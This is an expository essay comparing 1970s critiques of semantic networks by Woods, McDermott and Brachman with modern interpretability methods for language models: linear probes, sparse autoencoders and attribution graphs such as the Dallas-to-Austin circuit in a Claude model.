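# Do the old critiques of semantic networks undermine feature and circuit interpretations of neural networks?

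## Semantic networks, and what is now found inside neural networks

A semantic network stores knowledge as a diagram in which labelled nodes stand for concepts or things and labelled links stand for relations between them. In the 1970s and 1980s, William Woods, Drew McDermott, Ronald Brachman and other artificial intelligence researchers objected that these diagrams did not specify what their labels and links meant. Researchers who study the insides of trained neural networks now draw diagrams that look much like these, with nodes called "Texas" or "capital" and arrows between them. The question is whether the old objections also undermine the new diagrams and, if so, how much of what researchers claim about neural networks would then be in doubt.

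The objections were about meaning from the start. Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, thought semantic networks were worth pursuing, but wrote that nobody yet had a theory of them and asked what their notation could mean. An example makes it easier to see why anyone would ask that about a working program.

### Quillian's networks

Sowa, in *Semantic Networks*, traces the idea of semantic networks to a tree that the philosopher Porphyry drew in the third century. The tree illustrated Aristotle's way of defining a category by naming a wider class and then the trait that sets the category apart within it. The phrase dates from 1956, when Richard Richens proposed a "semantic net" of "naked ideas" as an intermediary between languages in machine translation.

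Later writers, though, usually had Ross Quillian's network in mind. In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) wanted a way to store word meanings so that a computer might use them somewhat as a person does. He took the meanings from an ordinary dictionary. A human coder looked up a word and turned each of its definitions into a small cluster of nodes. Each cluster had a "type" node at its head, which stood for that one sense of the word. "Plant" had three type nodes, for the living thing, the industrial apparatus and the act of putting something in the ground. Every other node in a cluster was a "token", a pointer to the type node of some other word. The cluster for "food", for example, contained a token for "live" that led to the cluster for "live", whose own tokens led to other clusters.

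Quillian allowed six kinds of link inside a cluster. One ran from a subclass to the class that contains it, and another attached a modifier. Two more grouped nodes, one into sets of alternatives and the other into sets that hold jointly. The last two, a subject link and an object link, together let the coder use any word as the relation between two others. Quillian thought he needed this because almost anything can be a relation in English, and the relations cannot be listed in advance.

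In this scheme, the full meaning of a word is everything one can reach by starting at its type node and following pointers until they run out. The network has no bottom layer of basic concepts, and its pointers lead only from words to other words. Its only connection to actual plants and food is through the coder, who drew on everyday knowledge as well as the dictionary.

Quillian's program compared two words by searching outward from each in turn. It tagged every node it reached with the starting word and the node it had just come from. When the search from one word reached a node that already had the other word's tag, the program could use the tags to retrace the path between the two words. A further program then put the path into rough English. Given "cry" and "comfort", the searches met at "sad", because to cry is to make a sad sound and to comfort can be to make something less sad. Psychologists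 came to call this kind of search spreading activation, but the "activation" is a tag on a node and has little in common with the activations of a neural network except the name.

Given "plant" and "live", the program found two routes between them. The shorter one stayed within the definition of a plant as a live structure. The longer one went through "food", because a plant gets food from the air and a being has to take in food to keep alive. Nobody had entered that connection as a statement. The program made it by joining two definitions, and Quillian counted the result as a simple inference. The test memories were small, each holding the definitions of at most twenty words. In a separate experiment on choosing the right sense of ambiguous words, the model got 12 of 19 right, according to Davies (1998).

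Quillian's 1966 network had no fixed hierarchy. The tidy tree that most people now picture came three years later, from experiments he ran with the psychologist Allan Collins. A corner of it goes like this:

canary — IS-A → bird — IS-A → animal

canary — CAN → sing

bird — CAN → fly

animal — HAS → skin

The tree stores each fact once, at the highest node where it is generally true. To find out whether a canary can fly, one follows the IS-A link from "canary" to "bird" and reads the answer there. Through this process, called inheritance, a node takes on the properties of the nodes above it unless its own entry overrides them, as "can't fly" does for the ostrich.

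Collins and Quillian proposed that people store knowledge in this way, and predicted that people would take longer to answer when they had more links to climb. The figures in *What Are Semantic Networks?*, an undated teaching text, fit this prediction. People took about 1.17 seconds to confirm that a canary is a bird and 1.23 to confirm that it is an animal. They took 1.30 seconds to confirm that it can sing, 1.38 that it can fly and 1.47 that it has skin. But Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic note in *Semantic Memory Redux* that later researchers often failed to find this effect of distance. They taught people invented categories to avoid the confusions that familiar words introduce, and found the effect in only one of their four experiments, where people had learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names.

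The rival theory that Murphy and colleagues describe holds that people keep a list of features for each concept and compare the lists. Whatever has the features of an animal counts as an animal. On this theory, the tree correctly describes how the categories relate, but people don't store it in memory. Murphy and colleagues also describe a 2004 neural network by the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland that learned to answer correctly whether a thing breathes or is a canary, although no node in the middle of the network stood for canaries.

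### Activations, directions and probes

A modern language model is also a neural network without ready-made concept nodes, but it is far larger. It consists of weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and it computes further numbers, called activations, from each input. Nearly all such models are transformers. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2026) explains plainly how they work. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total for a token is its residual stream. Within a layer, attention mostly carries information from one token to another, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. At the end, the model turns the last vector into probabilities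 for the next token.

None of these numbers has a name, but they do have some order. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in a small word-prediction network one could take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and land close to "queen". The same step worked for uncle and aunt. A difference in gender, in other words, corresponded to a *direction*: a fixed pattern of changes across the whole list of numbers. The hypothesis that networks encode properties in this way has become a working assumption of much of the field. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as a sum. If the text at some point calls for the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and each has its own vector c, then the hidden state h is

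h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. Researchers collect activations from many inputs, mark each input as having some property or lacking it, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list with one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the classifier does well on new inputs, w gives a direction along which one can read the property. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives an example in which a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds that the model is about to write in French.

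Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on the labels researchers choose. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62 to 75% accurate, which suggested that the model did not encode the board linearly. The researchers then trained probes on the same activations to distinguish the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's, and accuracy rose to 99%. The first probes had done worse because of the labels the researchers had chosen.

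### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. The obvious alternative is to go through the neurons one at a time and see what each responds to, and with language models this mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other. The usual explanation is superposition: the model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all have a separate axis. (A feature, in this literature, is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as standing for one property.)

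Two dimensions can represent three features if each feature is assigned one of three arrows of length 1, drawn from a point 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½. Discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer. If two features are present, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at a time, with some interference among them.

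A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let x be a vector of activations from one place in the model. The encoder turns it into a much longer list f, which may have tens of thousands or millions of entries, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

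loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

E and D are matrices that the SAE learns, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. If the loss had only this term, the network could just copy its input, as Grindrod points out. The second term penalizes every active entry of f, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, so the loss is lowest when the SAE rebuilds each x from a few entries. (Designers also have to limit the length of D's columns, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of f and lengthen the columns to compensate.) Each column of D is a direction in the model's activations. These directions are the SAE's features, and together they make up its dictionary. The part of x that the reconstruction misses, x − x̂, does not belong to any feature.

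*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many variants that now exist, along with their failures. In all of them, features begin as numbered entries with no names. To label an entry, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, pull out the passages on which the entry is most active, and look for what they have in common. If the passages for entry 20,417 are all about Texas, it becomes the "Texas" feature. The researchers are guessing at a word for a unit that already operates in the model, whereas Quillian's coder began with the word "plant" and built a node to suit it.

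Some of the guesses have held up. Grindrod describes the best-known case, in which Anthropic's researchers found a feature in a Claude model that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they pushed the residual stream hard in the feature's direction, the model would talk only about the bridge and described itself as the bridge. Grindrod cautions that such pushing usually takes a feature to strengths it would never reach on its own.

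### The Dallas diagram

Features by themselves form a list, and they have to be connected to make something like a network. Researchers call the result a circuit, meaning a subgraph of a model's components or features that they propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. Barez and colleagues date the circuits research programme to 2020, and point out that people were already extracting small state diagrams from neural networks in the 1990s.

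The following sections use an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

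To find out, they drew an attribution graph, which is a circuit for one prompt. They first built a stand-in for the model, in which 30 million learned features take over the work of the MLP neurons. The tool for this is a close relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLPs put out. The attention patterns they copied from the original model and held fixed. Where the stand-in and the original disagreed on this prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the gap, and nobody can interpret those. Then they estimated how much each active feature directly raises or lowers each later one, and these estimates are the edges of the graph. They dropped the nodes and edges that contributed little, read the passages behind the surviving features, and sorted related features by hand into groups with a common label. The main part of the simplified picture looks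 like this:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

"Texas" is a group of features that respond to passages related to Texas. The "say a capital" group pushes the output towards the name of a capital, and the "say Austin" group pushes it towards "Austin" in particular. The paths through "Texas" and "say a capital" meet at "say Austin", and the answer depends on both. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to the answer that bypasses "Texas".

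The Dallas graph differs from the canary network in several ways. Links in the older network have names, such as IS-A, CAN or HAS, while an edge in the Dallas graph has a strength and a sign, and the reader must supply the "is in" between Dallas and Texas. The canary's link to "bird" is also meant to be permanent, whereas the arrow from Dallas to Texas applies to a single prompt. The Dallas graph also describes the stand-in rather than Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude that they must test by intervention, which means changing activations inside the real model and observing the effect on its output. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

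Features can also be connected in other ways. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, take 16,384 features from each MLP layer of two small Google models and connect those that tend to be active together over a million tokens of text. A line between two features in their diagram therefore represents co-activation, which is different from one feature driving the other.

### A weak and a strong reading

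A reader of these diagrams could easily conclude that the model has learned a symbolic network of its own, and that researchers are now reading it off. This report calls that view the latent-network reading. The weak form holds that some properties have linear directions in a model's activations. The strong form holds that the whole computation is a graph of interpretable features, so a complete labelled diagram would be the program that the model runs.

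The split is based on Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which separates the claim that *some* of a network's features are directions from the claim that *all* of them are. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one "much more speculative", and observes that a long list of examples does little to establish the strong claim. The strong latent-network reading goes further, adding that people can understand the features and that the edges between them account for the computation. In the comments under the essay, Smith notes that being linear and being interpretable are logically independent, since a model might use directions that no human could name, or have nameable features in a format more complicated than a direction.

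Some known features have more complicated formats. For example, some models lay out the days of the week in a circle, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports interventions confirming that the models compute with the circle. This refutes the claim that all features are directions. It is less of a problem for the graph picture, because a node could presumably stand for a circle as well as a line.

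Even the weak form holds only in some cases. Lee and colleagues stress that a result for one property in one model does not carry over to other properties or models. Their survey lists work that found a linear encoding for the relation between a country and its capital, which appears very often in text, but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive. Other researchers looked for the IS-A relation itself and reported that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly at a right angle to the direction for "animal", as their theory of hierarchies requires. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so the finding is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

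The old objections about what labels mean can apply to the step from "this direction lets one predict that the output will be French" to "this direction *means* French", and to the use of the label "Texas" for a group of features that somebody sorted by hand. They do not affect measurements, such as a probe's accuracy or the model's output of "Austin", which would be the same if the features were numbered and never named.

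The critique also applies to arrows. Woods complained that links were drawn without specifying what they meant, and Brachman's 1983 paper *What is-a is and isn't* catalogued several meanings that people had given the label IS-A. That the Dallas features raise the Texas features on this prompt is a causal claim that an experiment can check. But someone who claims that the arrow is where the model stores the fact that Dallas is in Texas, or that changing the right weights would rewrite that fact, has to give the arrow a quite specific meaning, and Woods's question applies directly. The strong reading is the most vulnerable because it needs the claims about the labels, the arrows and the completeness of the graph all to be true.

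## Woods's objection: a link does not say what it means

Before Woods worked on semantic networks, he built LUNAR, a question-answering program that didn't use one. At a lunar science conference in January 1971, researchers typed in questions about the Apollo 11 moon rocks, and LUNAR answered 78% of them, as Woods recounts in his talk *The Right Tools* (2010). LUNAR could look things up and calculate, but it couldn't go from one fact to a related one as people do. Semantic networks were supposed to provide that ability. In another talk, *What's in a Link, Revisited* (2010), Woods remembers seeing labelled diagrams everywhere and deciding that they had nothing to do with semantics, though he used the name "semantic networks" because everyone else did.

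People expected a semantic network both to store facts and to lead from each fact to related ones. A list of logical statements could store the facts, and a separate index could link them. In his 1975 paper, Woods called the belief that a single structure could do both "merely an item of faith", and thought it quite possible that no such structure exists.

Woods used "semantics" in its dictionary sense, the relation between symbols and the things they stand for. He described two caricatures, the Linguist and the Philosopher, who each study part of the subject. The Linguist wants a notation that represents each meaning of an ambiguous English sentence differently. The Philosopher already has an unambiguous notation and wants to know under what conditions its sentences are true. A program that turns English into a diagram has done only the Linguist's part, and someone still has to explain what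 the diagram means. So Woods asked anyone proposing a notation to list the kinds of node and link, give the rules for combining them, and explain what each kind means. Authors usually left out the explanation. In *Extending the Expressive Power of Semantic Networks*, Schubert (1976) had a similar impression that people used the networks so informally, and in such different ways, that no precise definition could cover them all.

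### Telephones, heights and blows

Suppose a network contains a node with two links:

N12368 — SUPERC → TELEPHONE

N12368 — MOD → BLACK

Suppose a node is linked to "telephone" by SUPERC, which points to a wider concept, and to "black" by MOD, which points to a modifier. The node might stand for the idea of a black telephone, or the same links might mean that telephones are black, without specifying whether all or some are. If they mean that all telephones are black, a program asked the colour of a telephone it has no other information about should answer "black". If they only describe a black telephone, the program should have no answer. A person picks a reading from context, probably without noticing, but the program has only the links.

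The next example looks even more harmless:

JOHN — HEIGHT → 6 FEET

Now someone tells the program that John's height is *greater* than 6 feet. Most people, Woods thought, would not hesitate to write this:

JOHN — HEIGHT → (GREATERTHAN 6 FEET)

The HEIGHT link used to lead to a value, and now it leads to a condition that the value must meet. One can reconcile the two entries by rereading "6 FEET" as shorthand for the condition "equal to 6 feet". But to record "John's height is greater than Sue's" when neither height is known, HEIGHT has to lead to a node that stands for John's height itself, so that a GREATER link can run from there to a node for Sue's height. This gives HEIGHT a third meaning, and everyone has to reread the old entries to fit it.

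The problem also arises in practice. In the 2010 talk, Woods describes a Xerox database that listed the location of each copier so that a repairman could go and fix it. One copier was on a barge that travelled up and down the east coast on a regular schedule. The database had room for an address, but Xerox had only a condition on the address, which was that it had to be wherever the barge was scheduled to be.

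People also used the same notation for verbs:

JOHN — HIT → MARY

If we read this as we read the first HEIGHT link, we get "the hit of John is Mary". Woods saw authors put both kinds of link in one picture with nothing to tell them apart. We can repair this too by treating every link as a relation between two nodes, so that HEIGHT is short for "has a height equal to" and holds between x and y whenever height(x) = y. All these repairs work, but Woods objected to people making them without saying so. "It is not sufficient to leave it to the intuition of the reader," he wrote, because the machine, which has no intuition, also has to treat the two links correctly.

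### Links that build and links that assert

A link has two ends, which is awkward for relations among three things. To record that Y is between X and Z, people wrote something like this:

Y — LOCATION → (BETWEEN X Z)

They rarely explained what kind of thing (BETWEEN X Z) was. If it names a place, there is exactly one place between any two others, which is a poor model of the world. It could be the whole range of places between them, but then the link has to mean "is somewhere in". Woods preferred to read it as a condition with one open slot, "is between X and Z", which Y fills. He had no logical objection to that, but he noticed that it worked only because English happens to have the word "location", and he doubted anyone would find an equally natural way to split "John sold Mary a book" into two-place pieces.

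The better solution came from the linguist Charles Fillmore's work on "cases", the roles that people and things play in what a verb describes. The sale itself gets a node:

S13472 — VERB → SELL

S13472 — AGT → JOHN

S13472 — RECIP → MARY

S13472 — PAT → BOOK

John is the agent, Mary the recipient and the book the "patient", the thing that changes hands. This notation can handle any number of participants, but it changes the role of a link. The presence of the HIT link in the network is enough to represent a fact about John and Mary. The AGT link supplies only one part of a proposition, and the node S13472 has no meaning without all four links together. Woods called links like HIT assertional and links like AGT structural.

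Woods answered the objection that AGT is also an assertion, namely that John is the agent of S13472, by asking what each node stands for before anyone adds the link. The node for John might stand for the John Smith who works in the third office down the hall, and it stands for him whether or not he hits anybody. S13472 has no such independent identity, because without its links it doesn't stand for anything. Woods recorded what a node stands for with an EGO link, which points to a description of what the node's author created it to represent. Anything else in the network about the node is a further claim.

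In the telephone example, both of N12368's links are structural if the node is the concept of a black telephone. If the network is instead used to assert that telephones are black, SUPERC is structural and MOD is assertional. Woods admitted that the distinction does not settle whether this assertion is about all telephones.

One network can also use the same label in both ways. LOVE — AGT → HUMAN might mean that only humans can love, which is an assertion about the concept LOVE. In the node for "John loves Sally", AGT → JOHN fills a slot in one proposition. A program must distinguish the two kinds of node to handle AGT correctly in both.

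Giving propositions their own nodes also lets a network store a proposition without asserting it. If the only way to represent "John hit Mary" is a HIT link between John and Mary, the network cannot record that Sue *doubts* it without also recording that it happened. Schubert likewise mentions that proposition nodes give operators like "knows that" something to apply to. Woods thought a network needed some such way of representing propositions without asserting them in order to store what people say to each other.

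### Nodes for things that may not exist

Woods made the same point about nodes, using an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege that he took from W. V. Quine. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, but people had to discover this by observing the sky. If the phrases had the same meaning, understanding the words would have been enough. The phrases have the same extension (the thing they apply to) but different intensions (senses). A network therefore needs two nodes, which Woods called intensional nodes, one for the morning star and one for the evening star, and a separate statement that they are the same object.

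A program with such nodes cannot conclude that two things are different because it has two nodes for them, or that a thing exists because it has a node for it. "I need a wrench" requires a node for the wrench, though there may be no particular wrench that I need. To answer "Was the man bitten by a dog that had rabies?", the program has to build a description of a rabid dog and search for a match, but it should not record that such a dog exists. A rule that questions never create real objects would not work, because "Did the dog that bit the man have rabies?" is also a question, and it presupposes that there was a dog.

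Woods suggested treating *every* node as a description and adding an explicit claim of existence where it is warranted. He concluded that this would mean going back to the beginning and remaking all the earlier decisions about what a link asserts of a node, because they had assumed that nodes stood for real things.

Some nodes cannot even stand for one fixed description. In "Every boy loves his dog", the dog changes with the boy. Network builders usually handled words like "every" and "some" by attaching them to the noun as if they were adjectives, and here Woods could show that the notation loses information. "Every integer is greater than some integer" has two readings:

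∀x ∃y (x > y)

∃y ∀x (x > y)

The first reading allows a different y for each x and is true, while the second requires a single integer below all the others and is false. A network that marks one node EVERY and the other SOME does not distinguish between them. "Three lookouts saw two boats" is even more ambiguous. It can mean that a group of three saw a group of two, that each lookout saw two boats, or that each boat was seen by three lookouts.

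Woods knew of ways to do this properly. One could give each quantifier a node of its own, which governs the proposition below it. One could treat "every" as a relation between a set and a predicate. Or one could borrow a device from automatic theorem proving, the Skolem function, and write the true reading as x > f(x), where f picks out a suitable smaller integer for each x. In a network this means adding links from the "some" node to every node on which it depends. (The Skolem form is hard to deny, since putting "not" in front of it gives the wrong result.)

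Quantifier nodes make the notation more accurate, but they lengthen the direct connections that made networks attractive, which bears on the "item of faith" discussed earlier. The crude network for the lookouts had one link, labelled "see", from lookouts to boats. In the version with quantifier nodes, the route from lookouts to boats goes through two of them, and "see" belongs to a separate proposition attached to the second. Woods hoped that the longer routes would not matter much, but he allowed that one might need a separate index after all.

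### The dog that bit the man

The paper's most careful argument is about the sentence "The dog that bit the man had rabies." The sentence contains two propositions, that a dog bit the man and that the dog had rabies. Semantic networks commonly stored it by giving each proposition its own node and pointing both nodes to the same dog. Woods called this the shared subpart fallacy.

Swapping the two facts, to get "The dog that had rabies bit the man", produces the same network, because they still share one node for the dog. Yet the original sentence uses the bite to identify the dog and reports the rabies, while the swapped one does the reverse. The network also doesn't show whether the two facts came from one sentence or from separate remarks made days apart.

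Woods considered the objection that this doesn't matter because it is still true that the dog that bit the man has rabies. He replied by asking how the program would know, if the two facts arrived on different days, that they were about the same dog. Somebody must have identified the dog, which is the function of the clause "that bit the man". The shared node presupposes that identification but does not record how it was made.

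The loss would matter if we had to correct a mistake. Suppose we know only that the dog that bit the man had rabies, and we take the dog to be Rex. A witness then tells us that it was Fido. We should now attribute both the bite and the rabies to Fido, but a network that records them only as two separate properties of Rex gives us no reason to reassign the rabies when we reassign the bite.

Quillian had suggested to Woods that part of a sentence works like stage directions. In "The dog that bit the man had rabies," the listener uses "that bit the man" to find the right node, adds the rabies to it, and forgets the directions. Woods thought this plausible for many sentences, and perhaps true of people. But a listener who has never heard of the dog has to create a node, and then keep what it stands for (the dog that bit the man) separate from what the sentence says about the dog. Woods would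 put the bite at the end of the node's EGO link and leave the rabies outside. Even when the node already exists, the program needs a description to search with, and that description has to specify the dog and not the man. The program therefore still has to represent the clause, which Quillian's account was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Harry is John's uncle

Some researchers hoped to get round questions of meaning by having the network reduce all paraphrases of a statement to one standard, or canonical, form. Strictly, a canonical form is a computable function c that turns each expression into an equivalent one, such that

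e₁ is equivalent to e₂ if and only if c(e₁) = c(e₂)

One could test whether two sentences are equivalent by computing both forms and comparing them, without searching for a chain of steps from one sentence to the other.

Woods doubted that English has such a function. Mathematicians had proved that none exists for the word problem for semigroups, which asks whether one string of symbols can be turned into another by a fixed set of substitutions. If something that simple has no canonical form, he thought, it would be foolhardy to assume that English has one. This is an argument from analogy, not a proof. His other argument is stronger because it holds even if the function exists. A stored fact usually implies the answer to a question without being equivalent to it. For example, "John has a dog" implies that John has a pet, but it also specifies the kind of pet. The program therefore needs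 a way to follow implications in one direction, and it can then test whether two statements are equivalent by checking that each implies the other.

In 1963 Robert Lindsay described a program that stored families as compactly as possible, each as a father, a mother and their children. It had no entry for uncles, so it found them by looking for brothers of the father and brothers of the mother. This worked for answering questions, but not for storing the statement "Harry is John's uncle". Harry must be a brother of one of John's parents, but the program could not determine which, so it had no place to put him. Lindsay could only suggest entering him on both sides of the family, with a connection to indicate that one of the entries was wrong.

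Woods concluded that a network must be able to store "uncle" links directly, even though it can define "uncle" in simpler terms. It cannot store every uncle link, because it would then also have to store everything else it could infer, and those inferences may be unlimited. So some uncles will have explicit links, and the program will have to infer the others. Woods thought this mixture ruled out canonical forms.

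I would not put it that strongly, given Woods's definition of a canonical form. "Harry is John's uncle" and "Harry is John's father's brother" are different facts, so a canonical form can store them differently. A notation that includes "or" could express the first as "Harry is a brother of John's father or mother".

The case does rule out a store, like Lindsay's, that keeps only a few basic relations and needs a definite entry for each.

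### Meaning as a procedure

Woods also proposed representing a sentence's truth conditions with a procedure, something like a computer program, that determines whether the sentence is true in any given situation. He had worked out this idea in the 1960s for answering questions from a database. Logicians had explained how the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts, through words like "and", "not" and "every", but they said only that a simple sentence such as "snow is white" has truth conditions. A sentence is true or false in infinitely many possible situations, and neither a person nor a computer can store an infinite list. A procedure was the only finite thing Woods knew of that could cover every situation.

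He called this procedural semantics. He later wrote that the meaning of a noun is a procedure for recognizing or generating instances, and the meaning of a proposition is a procedure for determining whether it is true. To know the meaning of an action is to be able to do it, or to tell whether someone has done it. Woods cautioned in the 1975 paper that the best one can expect is a procedure that returns "true" in some cases, "false" in others, and sometimes no answer. Some procedures need historical data that nobody has, so one can only reason about what they would have returned.

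Procedures also give Woods a finite version of an intension. Two procedures can pick out the same things in different ways, as looking at dawn and looking at dusk both lead to Venus. Woods's own example comes from formal language theory. Context-free grammars and pushdown automata, a type of abstract machine, define the same class of languages, but it takes a theorem to show this. The two definitions therefore have the same extension but different meanings, since no theorem would be needed if they meant the same thing.

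Given a question about the average concentration of aluminum in each breccia (a kind of rock), LUNAR produced a small program to compute and print the average for AL2O3 for every item in the class TYPECS. TYPECS was the database's code for breccias, and AL2O3 is aluminum oxide, the form in which it recorded aluminum. Programs like this were enough to answer many questions. But when someone asked "What is a breccia?", LUNAR replied "S10046", the number of a sample that was a breccia, and when asked what S10046 was, it gave the same number again.

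LUNAR's procedures ended in a table, which was connected to actual rocks only because scientists had filled it in. Woods thought that sensors could connect a program to the world directly. In the 2010 talk, he imagines a robot that can identify snow, measure its colour and so check for itself whether snow is white. But the robot has to identify snow "properly", which requires a standard from outside the procedure. If "snow" meant whatever the robot's procedure picks out, a robot that called salt "snow" would be making no mistake. Some other researchers were not convinced that programs could embody meaning at all. *Some thoughts on procedural semantics* (Wilks 1982) reviews that dispute and contrasts the procedural view with accounts based on truth conditions or use.

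The complaint about links does not depend on how the dispute is resolved. Someone who thinks meaning consists of truth conditions rather than procedures still needs to know whether the HEIGHT link leads to a value or a condition.

### Tags for the links

In *Meaning and Links*, Woods (2007) returned to the 1975 paper and extended its ideas to table columns, record fields, and the classes of object-oriented programming. The problem is not limited to diagrams, since a column headed "height" raises the same questions as a HEIGHT link.

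His 2010 talk keeps the main demands of 1975. A notation should still be able to express quantifiers, propositions that nobody has asserted, things that may not exist, and the difference between the morning star and the evening star. What it adds is a way to mark links, which Woods calls quantificational tags. "Birds have wings", "people need vitamins" and "the person broke a window" could all appear in a network as one link between two nodes. But every bird has *some* wings, every person needs *every* vitamin, and the window is a single event. The tag AE, for "all" and "exists", turns a relation R into the claim

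∀x ∃y R(x, y)

where x ranges over birds and y over wings, while AA gives

∀x ∀y R(x, y)

for people and vitamins. Other tags distinguish kinds from individuals and links that describe from links that assert. With one set of tags, the node in the telephone example is a description of a black telephone, and with another it is the claim that telephones are black. Woods thinks of a tag as a contract between the person who enters the data and whoever writes the program that will use it.

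Woods also became more flexible about the line between definitions and facts. From about 1977, he and his colleagues at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman developed KL-ONE, a system that could work out where a new concept belonged in a hierarchy. Some later researchers in this tradition wanted such systems to classify things by definitions alone. Hofmeister (1994), in *Intensional Subsumption in a General Taxonomic Knowledge Representation Language*, describes a medical group's difficulty with this rule. "Treatable disease" is easy to define, but whether a particular disease is treatable is normally a fact about it and not part of its definition, so a program allowed to use only definitions will never recognize a treatable disease. The same problem arises with childless people and illegal acts. According to Hofmeister, Woods's answer was to keep definitions and facts distinct but let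 the program use both.

Woods told his 2010 audience that people had mistaken the original paper for an attack on semantic networks, when he had only wanted to find out what they could and could not do. He also said that Quillian once removed the labels from one of his own networks and printed the result, which was a giant nest of parentheses. Woods said the meaning had all been in the labels, and Drew McDermott later made a general test out of much the same idea. Tags would have preserved some of the structure in Quillian's printout, such as the difference between "every" and "some", but would not have revealed that any of it was about birds. The tags are designed to treat a relation like "have" as a black box, and somebody still has to supply the procedure inside it.

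## Labels, levels and logic: McDermott, Brachman and Hayes

In April 1976 Drew McDermott published a short comic paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", in a newsletter for AI researchers. According to a blog post of the same title (Paine, 2009), McDermott ridiculed three bad habits of the field and admitted to having them himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer would like a piece of code to do.

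McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The name assumes what the program was supposed to show, that a machine can understand something. McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled by it. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes this passage and applies it to present-day AI.

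G0034 is a "gensym", an arbitrary symbol of the kind that the programming language Lisp produces when a program needs a new name. McDermott proposed the same treatment for semantic networks, and spent three pages on IS-A. Here is one of his targets:

HAPPINESS — IS-A → STATE-OF-MIND

McDermott said the programmer should put gensyms in key places and "see if he still admires his system", as quoted in *Truly Part of You* on the site Read the Sequences. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the network contains only the claim that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You* extends the test to every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could work out from this that the program was about happiness.

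The test works differently for the loop and for the node. One can run G0034 on a story and see whether it answers questions about the story, and good answers could justify giving the loop its old name back. A node does nothing by itself, so any content G1072 has must come from what the rest of the program does when it reaches the node. In the happiness network, the program does very little. McDermott seems to have this in mind when he says the problem is getting a hearer to "notice" what it has been told, since a program can store a sentence about happiness without the sentence affecting what it does next.

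Renaming can also make good work look bad. A correct physics equation becomes unreadable if one replaces its letters with gensyms, but it stays correct. The test shows how much of a reader's confidence came from the English words, but it can't show that a structure is false or useless. In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, a survey of the systems that followed, Weida (1991) still thought the warning worth remembering, because the connection between a program's objects and real things is "largely in the mind of the system designer".

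### One link at five levels

Ronald Brachman was more interested in the links. In a 1979 paper, "On the Epistemological Status of Semantic Networks", he distinguished five levels at which people were reading the same kind of diagram. Woods's network for "John sold Mary a book" contained this link:

S13472 — AGT → JOHN

At Brachman's five levels, one could read it as follows.

| Level | What the link amounts to |
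|---|---|
| Implementational | The record for the sale contains the memory address of the record for John. |
| Logical | John fills the first place in the proposition sell(John, Mary, book). |
| Epistemological | The general concept of selling has a role for a seller, and John fills that role in this sale. |
| Conceptual | John is the agent of the event, "agent" being one of a few basic relations that people use in any language. |
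| Linguistic | John is the subject of the English verb "sold". |

The choice of level affects what else has to be true. The linguist and computer scientist Robert Simmons took the conceptual view and tried to define "agent" by what follows from it: the agent is animate, it is linked to a process, and that process has some effect on it. In *Extending the Expressive Power of Semantic Networks*, Schubert objected that the first two conditions only limit what can stand at either end of the link, and that the third is too vague to assess. He thought being an agent involved a complicated set of purposes and causes, which a network should spell out in terms of simpler events. Until someone did so, he regarded the label AGT as a mnemonic that distinguishes the first argument of a predicate from the second, and he would have been happy to call it A instead.

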